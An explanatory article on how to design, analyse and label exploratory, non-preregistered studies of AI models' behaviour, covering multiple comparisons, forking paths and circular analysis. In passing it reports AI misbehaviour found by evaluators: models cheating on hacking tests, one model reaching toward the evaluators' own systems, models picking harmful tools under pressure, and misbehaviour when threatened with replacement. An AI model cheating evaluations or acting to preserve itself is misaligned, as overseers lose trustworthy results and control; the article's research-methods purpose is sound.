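# How to report exploratory, non-preregistered evaluations of AI models' behaviour and values

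## What is an exploratory evaluation of a model's behavioural profile?

A behavioural profile is a summary of how an AI model tends to respond across a set of situations, usually given as several scores or rates. Most of the models concerned are large language models, which produce text in reply to text and run inside chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. A profile can cover how often a model refuses a request, how readily it agrees with a user who is wrong, or which of two moral principles it favours when they conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on over 300,000 requests that set one value against another. They found that Anthropic's Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini models emphasised emotional depth.

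An evaluation is exploratory when the researchers chose or changed their analysis based on the data. Zhang and colleagues' work was partly exploratory because they asked a model to describe in free-form text the values that set each model's responses apart from the others', which is an open-ended search rather than a test of a prediction.

### How researchers make a profile

The work starts with items, which are the individual questions, dilemmas or scenarios in a test. Researchers can borrow items, write them or have a model write them. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, borrowed 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from a survey that psychologists had already given to a nationally representative sample of Americans, so he could compare the models' answers with human ones. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large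 Language Models*, used only 21 purpose-made prompts. In one, the user assumes the Earth is flat and asks for help with a drone's flight path, which tests whether the model corrects the premise.

Zhang and colleagues took the third route. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and asked three models to write requests that bring each pair into conflict. In one request, a user who must address a board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs.

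Machine-written items are quick to make, but they do not always match the level their makers intended. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 8,376 items covering 28 tendencies, each item intended for a particular range on a scale from −3 to +3. A second model then rated the items without seeing the intended range. Its ratings matched that range exactly for 30.5% of the items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

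Next the researchers send the items to several models. The answers always come from a tested system, meaning a model version together with its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation), settings, tools, provider and date of access. A change in any of these can change the answers. Kirgis left the settings at each provider's defaults, which is also a choice.

The researchers then collect several responses to each prompt, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Kirgis asked most of his models each question ten times and averaged the results. Some providers report the probabilities of the most likely answers, and for their models he computed the average from those probabilities instead.

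Scoring is simple when the answer is itself a number, as in Kirgis's survey, where the models rated each act from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). Free text is harder to score, and researchers usually give it to a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's responses. Pei and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge, though it was also one of the eighteen models under test. It received the prompt, the response and a scoring guide, and returned a score and a justification. Zhang and colleagues split scoring into two steps, because asking a model directly for a number often gives unreliable scores. Their judge first wrote a set of possible answers to each request, ranging from one that strongly opposes a value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6), and then matched each response to one of them.

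The last part is the summary, which may be a rate, a position on a scale or a type. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a rate, the percentage of test runs in which each model tried to cheat. Pei and colleagues reported scores between 0 and 1, and also sorted their models into types based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality questionnaire. Sixteen of the eighteen models fell into just two types, but models of the same type can differ widely. Claude Opus 4.1 and xAI's Grok 4 were both classed as "The Executive", yet on resistance to false premises Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.00 and Grok 4 scored 0.25.

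### Propensity and capability

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still produce a poor one, because it tends to give certain jobs to people of a certain age or gender.

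They also show that the two quantities behave differently in mathematics. Psychologists commonly model the chance that a test-taker succeeds on an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

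P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range in which the tendency serves the task, and A scales the result so that the peak is 1. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the $500 gamble, an over-cautious one takes the certain $10, and only a chooser in between takes the $30 gamble, which pays the most on average. So a high score on a propensity scale, unlike a high score in arithmetic, is not necessarily good.

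Separating a model's propensities from its capabilities in an experiment takes some care. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses "propensity" more narrowly, for the likelihood that a model would take harmful actions if it had the means. It gave each model two simulated tools for one task, a safe one and a harmful one, told the model that both would achieve the same end, and warned it against the harmful one. Since either tool would do the job, lack of skill could not explain why a model picked the harmful one. This separates propensity from capability well, but the choice is uneven because calls to the safe tool returned error messages while the pressure on the model rose. The score therefore measures how readily a model abandons a safe route that keeps failing.

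One set of runs can sometimes provide evidence of both a model's abilities and its inclinations. AISI set out to measure hacking skill by having models search a simulated network for a hidden string of characters under stated rules. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to break the rules. If AISI had not checked the records by hand, successful cheating would have looked like ability. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Although that run gave no evidence of the model's hacking skill on the assigned task, it provided a good deal of evidence about what the model was inclined to do when stuck.

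### Who makes profiles, and for whom

Kirgis is an academic, as are most of the people behind the battery of 28 tendencies. AI companies also make profiles, often including their own models. Zhang and colleagues include researchers at Anthropic, and several of Pei's co-authors work at Huawei, whose Pangu models were among the eighteen tested. Among government bodies, AISI's US counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched old records of agent tests for cheating. Independent testers such as the nonprofit METR evaluate models on behalf of neither companies nor governments. Developers can use a profile to find places where their written rules for a model conflict, which was Zhang and colleagues' main purpose. Kirgis wrote for policymakers and for consumers choosing between models, and AISI needs to know how far it can trust its own test results.

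### An invented example study

The following study is invented, and so are its six models. It will serve as the example from here on.

A group of researchers wants to know what models do when a user's instruction conflicts with honesty. They test six models, two from each of three developers: A and B, C and D, and E and F. A, C and E have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that training produced and run the model themselves. B, D and F are closed, so outsiders can use them only through a company's service.

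The researchers write 100 dilemmas similar to the request for a caveat-free paragraph about cloud costs. They word each dilemma in two ways, keeping the facts the same, to see whether phrasing alone changes the answers. They give each wording to each model ten times, which produces 2,000 responses per model and 12,000 in all. They then measure how often each model chooses honesty over the instruction.

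Telling the truth in such a dilemma takes little skill, so this mainly measures propensity, but the result also depends on whether the model notices the conflict. A model that missed the conflict would follow the instruction without any leaning towards dishonesty, and its responses would look the same as those of a model that noticed it and followed the instruction anyway.

The researchers published no plan beforehand. They decide which models, dilemmas and wordings to compare after they have looked at the responses.

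### When the analysis was fixed, and what it claims

Preregistration is a public, time-stamped record of hypotheses, methods and analyses that researchers make before they collect data. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes how researchers enter their plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records the date, then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departure from it. Clinical trials have long had to be registered, and psychology adopted the practice later. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for extending it to behavioural experiments on AI models. As *Consistent and Precise Description of Research Outputs* explains, people have used the word "preregistration" for different documents made at different times, and the 2025 edition of the Transparency and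 Openness Promotion guidelines, a set of standards for journals, replaces it with narrower terms such as "study protocol" and "analysis plan".

An analysis is confirmatory if researchers fixed it before seeing the data in order to test a stated hypothesis. It is exploratory if they chose or changed it in light of the data, in which case it can suggest hypotheses but not test them. According to the Center for Open Science, the same data cannot both generate a hypothesis and test it, and changing the test even slightly makes the analysis exploratory. This is because someone who picks a comparison after seeing the results can easily pick one that arose by chance.

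A single study can contain both exploratory and confirmatory analyses. In *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), the researchers preregistered three hypotheses and tested each on four models in two languages, which gave 24 confirmatory tests. They also sorted the models into types. Before that analysis, they wrote down twelve predictions in an internal document, and eight of them held. They were right to label the typology exploratory, because the internal document had no public time stamp that outsiders could check.

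A descriptive claim states what researchers observed under stated conditions, without saying why it happened. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) defines description as "a quantitative summary of certain features of the world". It separates description from prediction and from working out how things would have gone had the world been different, which a causal claim requires. Each task has its own standard of success, and *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that success at one does not establish success at another. NIST makes a careful descriptive claim when it says that its cheating figures show what its current tool for reading transcripts detected and are not absolute statements about any model.

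Whether an analysis is confirmatory or exploratory depends on when researchers settled on it, and either kind can lead to a descriptive or a causal claim. The study of honesty could therefore have produced any of the four combinations.

| | Descriptive claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis fixed and registered in advance | The rate at which each model chose honesty, by wording, as the plan laid down | The effect on honesty of one sentence that the researchers added to a random half of the prompts, as the plan laid down |
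| Analysis chosen after seeing the data | A comparison by topic that occurred to the researchers as they read the responses | The same comparison, with the difference put down to how the developers trained their models |

Researchers can thus preregister a purely descriptive study. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends that researchers without a hypothesis register their research questions, analysis plan and criteria for interpreting the results. The Center for Open Science's guidance, however, asks for at least one confirmatory test in every preregistration.

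Researchers have built preregistered propensity studies around questions. For example, in AISI's *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) asked how strongly various features of a situation, such as a threat to replace the model, explain behaviour that humans would disapprove of. They varied twelve such features independently and at random across 11 simulated settings and 23 models, so they can draw conclusions about the features' effects. They are less sure of their comparisons between more and less capable models, because they could not vary a model's capability.

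Pei and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. They compared eighteen finished models, found large differences in how the models handled false premises, and called these a direct result of deliberate training strategies. That may be plausible, but the comparison cannot support it because no two of the models differed only in training strategy. Kirgis also found differences between providers but only described them, writing that his study had no clear causal inference strategy and could not show where in training the differences arose.

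The hypothetical study belongs in the lower left cell of the table, but only as long as its researchers do what Kirgis did. They have 12,000 responses from six finished models, and they neither controlled nor observed the models' training.

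## Why does it matter whether the analysis was planned in advance?

The researchers in the invented study have 12,000 responses and no plan for analysing them. They could compare models, developers, topics or wordings, and some of those comparisons will show differences that arose by chance. If they publish only the most striking differences, readers cannot tell how many other comparisons they made, and so cannot judge how surprising the published differences are.

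### How a search turns into a finding

Researchers often judge a difference by its p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if none really existed. By convention they call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When there is nothing to find, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of giving a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly giving none. If researchers run k independent tests with nothing to find in any of them, the chance that every test comes out clean is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is the rest:

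1 − 0.95^k.

If there are no real effects and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95^k for k tests. That is about 23% for five tests, 51% for fourteen and 64% for twenty.

Suppose the researchers sort their 100 dilemmas into 20 topics and test, for each topic, whether the open-weight models (A, C and E) choose honesty at a different rate from the closed ones (B, D and F). Even if the two groups behave identically on every topic, the researchers have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. This figure assumes that the tests are independent and that each uses a 5% significance threshold. When tests share data, as the fifteen possible comparisons between pairs of the six models do, the chance is usually lower than for the same number of independent tests, but still well above 5%.

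Small choices in the analysis add further tests that nobody counts. Some responses will neither follow the instruction nor tell the truth, for instance when a model asks for more information. The researchers could score these as honest, score them as dishonest or leave them out. They could also pool the two wordings, or use only the first or only the second. Together, these choices give nine defensible versions of every topic test. The nine results will be similar, but each extra version makes it more likely that at least one will reach p < 0.05 by chance.

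Selective reporting hides how many tests the researchers ran. If they test twenty topics and publish only the one significant result, readers will assume a 5% risk of a false positive, when the risk of getting at least one across the twenty tests was 64%.

Researchers can hide it further by writing the hypothesis after seeing the result and presenting it as a prediction, which is called hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing. Say the significant topic is medicine, and the closed models were more honest. The researchers could write that they expected this, because a company that runs its own service fears being blamed for medical harm. If the open-weight models had been more honest, the researchers could have written that public scrutiny keeps open developers careful. When researchers can give a reasonable-sounding explanation for either result, the data could not have proved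 them wrong.

Psychology went through a crisis over results of this kind. Vaccaro recounts that the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated published studies in 2015 and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. The effects in the repeats were about half as large. Undisclosed searching is one likely reason for the gap, along with small samples and journals' preference for positive results.

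### The garden of forking paths

Whether an analysis was planned in advance can matter even if the researcher ran only one test, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. A p-value describes how often a procedure would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It therefore depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, as well as on what they did with the data they had.

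Gelman and Loken write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices behind the test, such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. If the researcher fixes φ in advance, the p-value has its usual meaning. In "fishing", the researcher runs many tests and reports the best one. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead run one test but let the data influence which test it is, which they write as T(y; φ(y)). These researchers can truthfully deny fishing, yet their p-value is still wrong, because different data would have led them to a different test.

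Their hypothetical study compares how Democrats and Republicans do on a mathematics test when its questions are about health care and when they are about the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher can reason that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women may be more sensitive to context. Either choice seems to follow from the theory, so the researcher never feels that they are choosing.

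Researchers have the same freedom in real studies. In 2013, one team reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, which it defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle. Another team, in a paper on voting published in the same journal that year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and dropped the remaining days. Gelman and Loken accept that the first team had not searched through analyses for a significant result, but they object that a pattern in red alone, or in pink alone, would have supported its theory equally well. Gelman's later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), extends the point to data preparation, where researchers also choose whether to exclude or recode cases.

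The same thing could easily happen in the invented study. Its researchers read the responses, notice that model D gives in to the user unusually often in workplace dilemmas, and run one test, which gives p = 0.01. If model B had stood out in medical dilemmas, they would have tested that instead.

Gelman and Loken add that multiple comparisons matter much less when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. People who test AI models can collect very large samples, but this reduces only some of the noise. Asking a model the same dilemma a thousand times shows very precisely how it answers that dilemma in that wording, but not whether it would give the same answer to a different dilemma on the same topic.

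Studies that give many analysts the same data show how much defensible choices can change a result. In one study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) recounts that twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference.

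Bertran and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI analysts. They gave four language models three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate, and collected almost 5,000 analyses. A separate AI auditor rejected about a third of them as invalid. The remaining analyses still disagreed, in one dataset even about the direction of the effect. Telling an analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions modestly. Telling it to look for supporting analyses had a much larger effect. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones.

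### How many choices an experiment on AI models contains

In the studies above, the data already existed and only the analysis varied. Someone who tests an AI model also chooses the model, writes the prompts and decides how to collect the answers. Vaccaro lists 31 researcher degrees of freedom in such experiments and sorts them into seven groups. The right-hand column applies each group to the invented study.

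| Group | Examples | What the invented study's researchers could do after seeing results |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Family, version, temperature (how random the choice of words is), limit on length | Replace a model with a newer version that gives a clearer pattern |
| Surroundings | Memory, tools, placing an instruction in the system prompt or the user's message | Move the user's instruction into the system prompt |
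| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, order of instructions | Write a third wording and drop one of the first two |
| Design | Tasks, items, number of responses | Remove the dilemmas on which all six models agree |
| Handling of responses | Scoring rules, refusals, retries | Count a refusal as honest, or ask again until the model answers |
| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, exclusions | Switch from an average rate to the number of dilemmas with an honest majority |
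| Reporting | Omitted results, HARKing, undisclosed pilot studies | Leave out model F |

These choices multiply. Three options at each of seven stages already give 3^7 = 2,187 specifications, and the published paper normally describes one.

Vaccaro demonstrated the effect with anchoring, a well-established human bias. If someone first asks you whether a river is longer or shorter than 9,000 kilometres, your own estimate of its length will probably be higher than if they had said 900. To see whether language models behave similarly, she varied:

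- nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama)
- three system prompts: one giving the model a human-like persona, one offering an incentive, and none
- three distances between the anchor and the plausible answer
- three ways of delivering the anchor
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers, keeping them or excluding them.

That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications. For each, she computed an anchoring index, which is near 0 when the anchor has no effect and positive when it pulls the estimate towards itself. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, but the models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0.

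A researcher could therefore choose a defensible specification that shows human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. Vaccaro points out that the selected result could even look like a robustness check. For example, someone could report consistent anchoring in three models from different developers without mentioning the models and prompts that showed none.

She calls the demonstration illustrative and makes no claim about whether language models really anchor. It shows how much room a selective researcher would have, but not that researchers do search in this way. The full range probably exaggerates how far two careful studies would disagree, because each specification covers a single model and a single question. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between the nine models, and an ordinary study would remove some of the rest by averaging over several questions.

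### Circular analysis

Researchers testing for rare bad behaviour face a further problem, because they often have to redesign a scenario before the behaviour appears. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI typically saw no cases in the first versions of their scenarios. They use a hypothetical study to show what can go wrong next.

A team writes a scenario in which a company threatens to discontinue a model, and the model behaves well. The team keeps changing and rerunning the scenario until the model misbehaves. Then it removes only the threat, finds that the model misbehaves less, and concludes that the model was trying to preserve itself. But the misbehaviour would probably have fallen anyway, because a result selected for being extreme is usually followed by a more ordinary one (regression to the mean). The analysis is circular because the team selected the scenario for the behaviour it then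 set out to explain.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, whatever the scenario contains, and a team tries 20 versions with 50 runs each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one version will show three or more cases, a rate of at least 6%. If the team keeps that version, removes the threat from the scenario and runs it 50 more times, it should expect one case on average. The rate would appear to have fallen by two thirds or more, although the threat had no effect.

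The team could catch this kind of luck by rerunning the chosen version before changing it. A rerun would not catch a second kind, in which repeated editing produces a prompt that really does cause misbehaviour, but only because of some accident of its wording. Almost any edit, even removing a sentence about the weather, might then lower the rate as much as removing the threat. To attribute the fall to removing the threat, the team would need to see the same fall across scenarios that it had not tuned with the threat in place.

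Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem in their own study by testing each revision on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models, and by looking for revisions that raised the average rate. They think this protects their comparisons between features, but it cannot show that the results carry over to more natural settings. They had also preregistered the study, but a registered plan for the final comparison would not have been enough protection by itself, because the tuning happens before that comparison.

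### Does preregistration make sense when an experiment costs a dollar?

Cost used to limit how many versions of an experiment researchers could try. Experiments on people offer many choices, but each new version requires recruiting and paying participants. Running a model on a conventional benchmark is cheap, but the fixed questions and scoring leave little to adjust. Vaccaro argues that behavioural experiments on AI have both problems, since there are thousands of defensible specifications and trying another takes seconds and costs pennies.

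In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the low cost. He had rerun classic economics experiments on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, for about $50 in total. He argued that preregistration works because ordinary experiments have a substantial fixed cost, and he could not see what it would achieve for an experiment that costs "$1 and 30 seconds". He proposed that researchers publish experiments that anyone can rerun at the push of a button, so that others can check whether small changes in wording alter the result.

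Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because searching becomes easy and leaves no trace in the published paper. Registration restores some of the friction that cost used to provide. She compares this with meta-analysis, in which researchers combine the results of existing studies. Reanalysing published studies also costs almost nothing, yet many researchers now support registering meta-analyses in advance, because the choice of which studies and outcomes to include leaves a lot of room for searching.

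They disagree partly because they want the experiments for different purposes. Horton used language models as stand-ins for people, to find ideas worth testing on real people later. If a search produced a false lead, the human experiment would expose it. A behavioural profile has no such second stage, because the model is the subject and readers may treat the profile as the final result. Horton's argument is therefore much stronger for his use than for profiles.

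Vaccaro's reply also has a weakness, because a researcher can try fifty prompts and then register the best one. On her proposed registration form, researchers would state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. She acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie. Preregistration helps honest researchers most, since they might otherwise forget how many versions they tried or persuade themselves that they had expected the result.

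Results are also easier to confirm when evaluations are inexpensive to run. Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance, and they do not want to restrict researchers to planned analyses. Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest following an exploratory study with a preregistered repeat. They cite a team of psychologists that found a large, significant effect and then repeated the study with a fixed plan and a large new sample. The repeat had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first estimate, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

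The invented study's researchers could do the same for a few dollars by registering one comparison, writing 100 new dilemmas and running the models on them. The dilemmas need to be new because rerunning the old ones would check only the randomness in the models' answers and would repeat any peculiarities of the dilemmas that suggested the comparison.

The revised version of Horton's paper, published in February 2026 with two co-authors, omits the one-dollar argument from its conclusion. Horton, Filippas and Manning warn of "prompt hacking", in which researchers try prompts until one gives the result they want, and compare it to the misuse of p-values. They recommend repeating each experiment under many variations and publishing the code. For a question about whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, they translated the prompt into ten languages, had a model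 write ten alternative scenarios, and had it write ten more intended to change the answers. Because a model wrote the variations, the researchers had less control over them, which made it harder to pick favourable prompts, though they could still choose which sets to report. Vaccaro proposes that researchers list every variation in advance and report them all.

Publishing the code lets others rerun the experiment, see whether they get the same numbers and try new wordings, which a preregistered plan alone does not. But code for the final experiment does not show which prompts and models the researchers abandoned. Vaccaro adds that it leaves the checking to reviewers, who have little time and must pay for their own runs. The experiment may also become impossible to repeat if a company withdraws the model. Horton recognised this in 2023 and suggested rerunning the experiment on newer models.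 That would show whether the finding extends to them, but not whether the original result was sound, which is one reason Vaccaro recommends keeping complete records of prompts and responses.

### Do preregistered studies give different results?

Most of the direct evidence comes from research on people. Vaccaro, citing three papers, writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results (those showing no significant effect). We would expect this if planning prevented false positives. However, the researchers in these comparisons chose whether to preregister. Those who did may have been more careful in general, used larger samples or tested less likely hypotheses, and any of these could produce the same pattern.

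Journals' publication decisions may also explain some of the difference. One of the three papers compares ordinary psychology articles with registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before the results exist. The journal then cannot reject a study for finding nothing, so null results would be more common among registered reports even if the plan had not changed how anyone analysed the data.

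The most recent of the three, by van den Akker and colleagues in 2024, compared preregistered psychology studies with similar non-preregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but the comparison found neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects among them, so it does not support the general statement. Preregistration may therefore do less in practice than the arithmetic suggests, particularly when a plan is vague enough to leave many choices open.

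## How should a study that was not preregistered be labelled?

Researchers who did not preregister a study can still use a label to tell readers how they arrived at their results. The label is a short statement of what they planned, when they planned it and what they had already seen.

Many papers have no label at all. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) examined 115 articles from two biostatistics journals. These articles tested statistical methods on data, much as a profile tests AI models on dilemmas. None described any part of the work as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one contained explicit hypotheses. Yet authors frequently wrote that their results were "as expected", and readers cannot find out what was expected or whether the expectation came before the results.

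Lange and colleagues suspect that "pseudo-confirmatory" findings, their term for results wrongly presented as the outcome of a planned test, are fairly common in this literature. Adding a significance test does not solve the problem, because a researcher can also run one on an unplanned comparison.

### What "exploratory" leaves out

Suppose two teams each run their own version of the invented honesty study without registering it. One team, the planners, writes a private plan first. The other, the searchers, tries things until a pattern appears. A full label would cover six points, and the teams would fill them in very differently.

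| What readers need to know | Planners | Searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the team registered anything | No | No |
| Whether it had a private plan, and when it wrote it | Yes, the day before the main run | No |
| What it had seen when it settled on the analysis | Twenty trial responses from model A | All the responses |
| How many wordings, models and scoring rules it tried | Two, six and one | Eleven, nine and three |
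| What it dropped | Nothing | Nine wordings, three models and two scoring rules |
| Which analyses it chose after seeing the results | One comparison by topic | All of them |

Calling both studies "exploratory" would hide a difference between them, though few readers would object to either team using the word. The searchers had 11 × 9 × 3 = 297 combinations of wording, model and scoring rule to choose from and published 2 × 6 × 1 = 12 of them, while the planners published everything they ran in the main study. The word is also partly wrong for the planners, because the comparison by topic was the only one they chose after seeing the data. Their comparison between models followed a plan, although outsiders have to take their word for that.

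The number of attempts matters even when nobody did anything improper. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tests fifteen prompts before choosing one. Developing a prompt is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, but the researcher may have chosen that prompt because it produced the expected pattern. Readers who know about the other fourteen prompts can take this into account.

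"What the team had seen" includes other people's results. A researcher who borrows a published set of questions may already know how older models answered them and have based a hypothesis on those answers. Lange and colleagues describe the same problem in machine learning, where many studies reuse a few popular datasets. In a survey they cite of papers from 2008 to 2010, 63.9% of the studies drew data from a single repository. A hypothesis that came from one study can then be "tested" in another on some of the same data.

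### Between a registered plan and no plan

Lange and colleagues suggest that exploration and confirmation may be best seen as two ends of a continuum. Recent studies of AI models fall at several points along it.

Near the confirmatory end, researchers register a plan and list every departure from it. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, registered twice on AsPredicted. They tested whether the motives that Google's Gemma 4 12B attributes to a whistleblower match what it represents internally, as measured from its internal activity. In a section on deviations they report, among other changes, that after the first registration they scaled their measurements against different texts and, after a first analysis, changed how they computed uncertainty. They also report that the data did not support their first hypothesis and that the test of the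 second was uninformative. They mention a much smaller gap in the second registration, which had not fixed how many random resamples of the data they would use to compute their intervals. They used 10,000. Readers can check these statements against the registrations on AsPredicted.

Other researchers revise the plan in public as they go. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured how often open models choose an action that they themselves judge to be wrong. Reblitz-Richardson registered the study before any test scenario existed and recorded each later decision as a dated amendment. By the paper's own classification, ten of the 63 amendments came after a relevant result. For the two of these that concern the main set of scenarios, the paper reports the verdict under both options. Another, for an additional model, introduced a new threshold for a check on the measurements.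 The result passes the new threshold but fails the registered one, and the limitations section reports both outcomes.

That classification lets a sceptical reader set aside the ten late amendments and see what remains. Without it, "preregistered" would cover both decisions made before there were any data and decisions made after the results were known.

A private plan is weaker, because nobody outside the team can confirm its date. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether models have internal components that handle moral judgements only. They tested 14 open-weight models on pairs of short phrases, such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". An appendix sorts their decisions by time:

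- Before running any model on the new phrases, they fixed six hypotheses, the analyses and how they would interpret each possible outcome.
- Before seeing any results, they made eight additions, including a new form for the people who rated the phrases.
- Once they knew the main results, they designed further tests, and for each one they wrote down how they would read the possible outcomes before running it.

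Labelling decisions only as planned or exploratory would hide the middle group, which came late but which the results could not have influenced. However, the appendix mentions no public registration, and the paper lists the code, the ratings and the result files as released materials but not the plan. Readers therefore have only the researchers' word for the dates, as they did for the internal document of twelve predictions in the study of ethical instructions.

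Liga and colleagues also use "exploratory" for an analysis with a fairly strict rule. They had decided to interpret a comparison only if two counts differed by at least four. The counts differed by three, so they called the comparison uninformative.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) has a much shorter statement: "This study was non-confirmatory; no hypotheses were preregistered." This keeps readers from mistaking the study for a planned test, but it leaves out whether the team had a private plan and how many prompts it tried.

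Meyer and colleagues give some of the missing information elsewhere in their paper. They report that they excluded no items or participants and dropped only results from runs that exceeded the computers' memory. Their 46 open-weight models include nearly every model on a public platform that met three stated criteria. These are good disclosures, since a crash for lack of memory is unlikely to depend on whether the answers suited the researchers. But they are in several places, and a reader could easily miss one.

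### Where the label belongs

Meyer and colleagues state that their study was non-confirmatory under the heading "Ethics and preregistration", near the end of the paper. In the abstract, they write that their results "demonstrate" that the profiles are artefacts of the test. The effect is large and appears in all ten prompting conditions they tried, so they may be right to be confident. But someone who reads only the abstract will not learn that the study was non-confirmatory.

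Liga and colleagues are more thorough, with "exploratory" in section headings and several table captions. Their abstract still mixes the two kinds of result, because it includes two experiments without labelling them exploratory. One is a test they designed after they knew the main results, using 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgements. The other is on the models' internal activity, and they label it exploratory in the appendix.

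The same thing can happen in a preregistered study. Wu and Shi write in their abstract that they compared the model's ratings with its internal activity "in two preregistered studies". They then report what the model wrote in free text and what happened when they altered its internal activity. Their second registration lists both analyses as exploratory, but a reader of the abstract would naturally assume that they had registered them as tests.

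A label belongs in the abstract, beside each result it applies to, in the captions and in the limitations. Captions matter because people copy figures into slides and posts without the surrounding text. Putting the label in a separate sentence is risky even in the abstract. Suppose the researchers in the invented study write:

*Model D gave in to the user more often in workplace dilemmas. This analysis was exploratory.*

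A journalist who quotes the first sentence has dropped the label without changing a word. It is safer to build the label into the claim:

*In a comparison that we chose after reading the responses, model D gave in to the user more often in workplace dilemmas.*

This version is longer, but someone would have to edit it to remove the warning. Readers also learn what happened, which the word "exploratory" doesn't convey. The conclusion of Reblitz-Richardson's paper has a similar sentence, which separates what follows "by the pre-registered rule" from what "a post-hoc ratio reading" suggests.

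Researchers should choose their verbs as carefully as the label. If they write that the data "confirm" a difference, or that a model behaved "as predicted", they contradict an "exploratory" label elsewhere in the paper, and readers are more likely to remember the verb.

### Vaccaro's advice for unregistered work

Vaccaro does not want to ban unregistered experiments. Her advice on them amounts to four requirements, some for researchers and some for journals and reviewers.

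Researchers should label exploratory work clearly and keep it separate from confirmatory claims. Journals and conferences should ask them whether they preregistered and, if not, to justify why. Good reasons include not knowing which behaviours would turn up and reanalysing responses that somebody else had already published. "We did not think of it" is a worse reason, but it still helps readers judge how much planning took place.

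The next thing to disclose is which prompts, models and settings the researchers tried on the way to the published version. This is difficult to do from memory, but every call to a model can be logged, so a team that keeps its logs from the first trial can count its attempts instead of estimating them.

Reviewers should expect comprehensive robustness analyses, which repeat the main analysis under other defensible choices. If the researchers in the invented study report that closed models were more honest about medicine, they should show that result for all nine ways of scoring unclear responses and handling the two wordings. They should also show the results for the other 19 topics, so that readers know the medicine result was the most striking of twenty.

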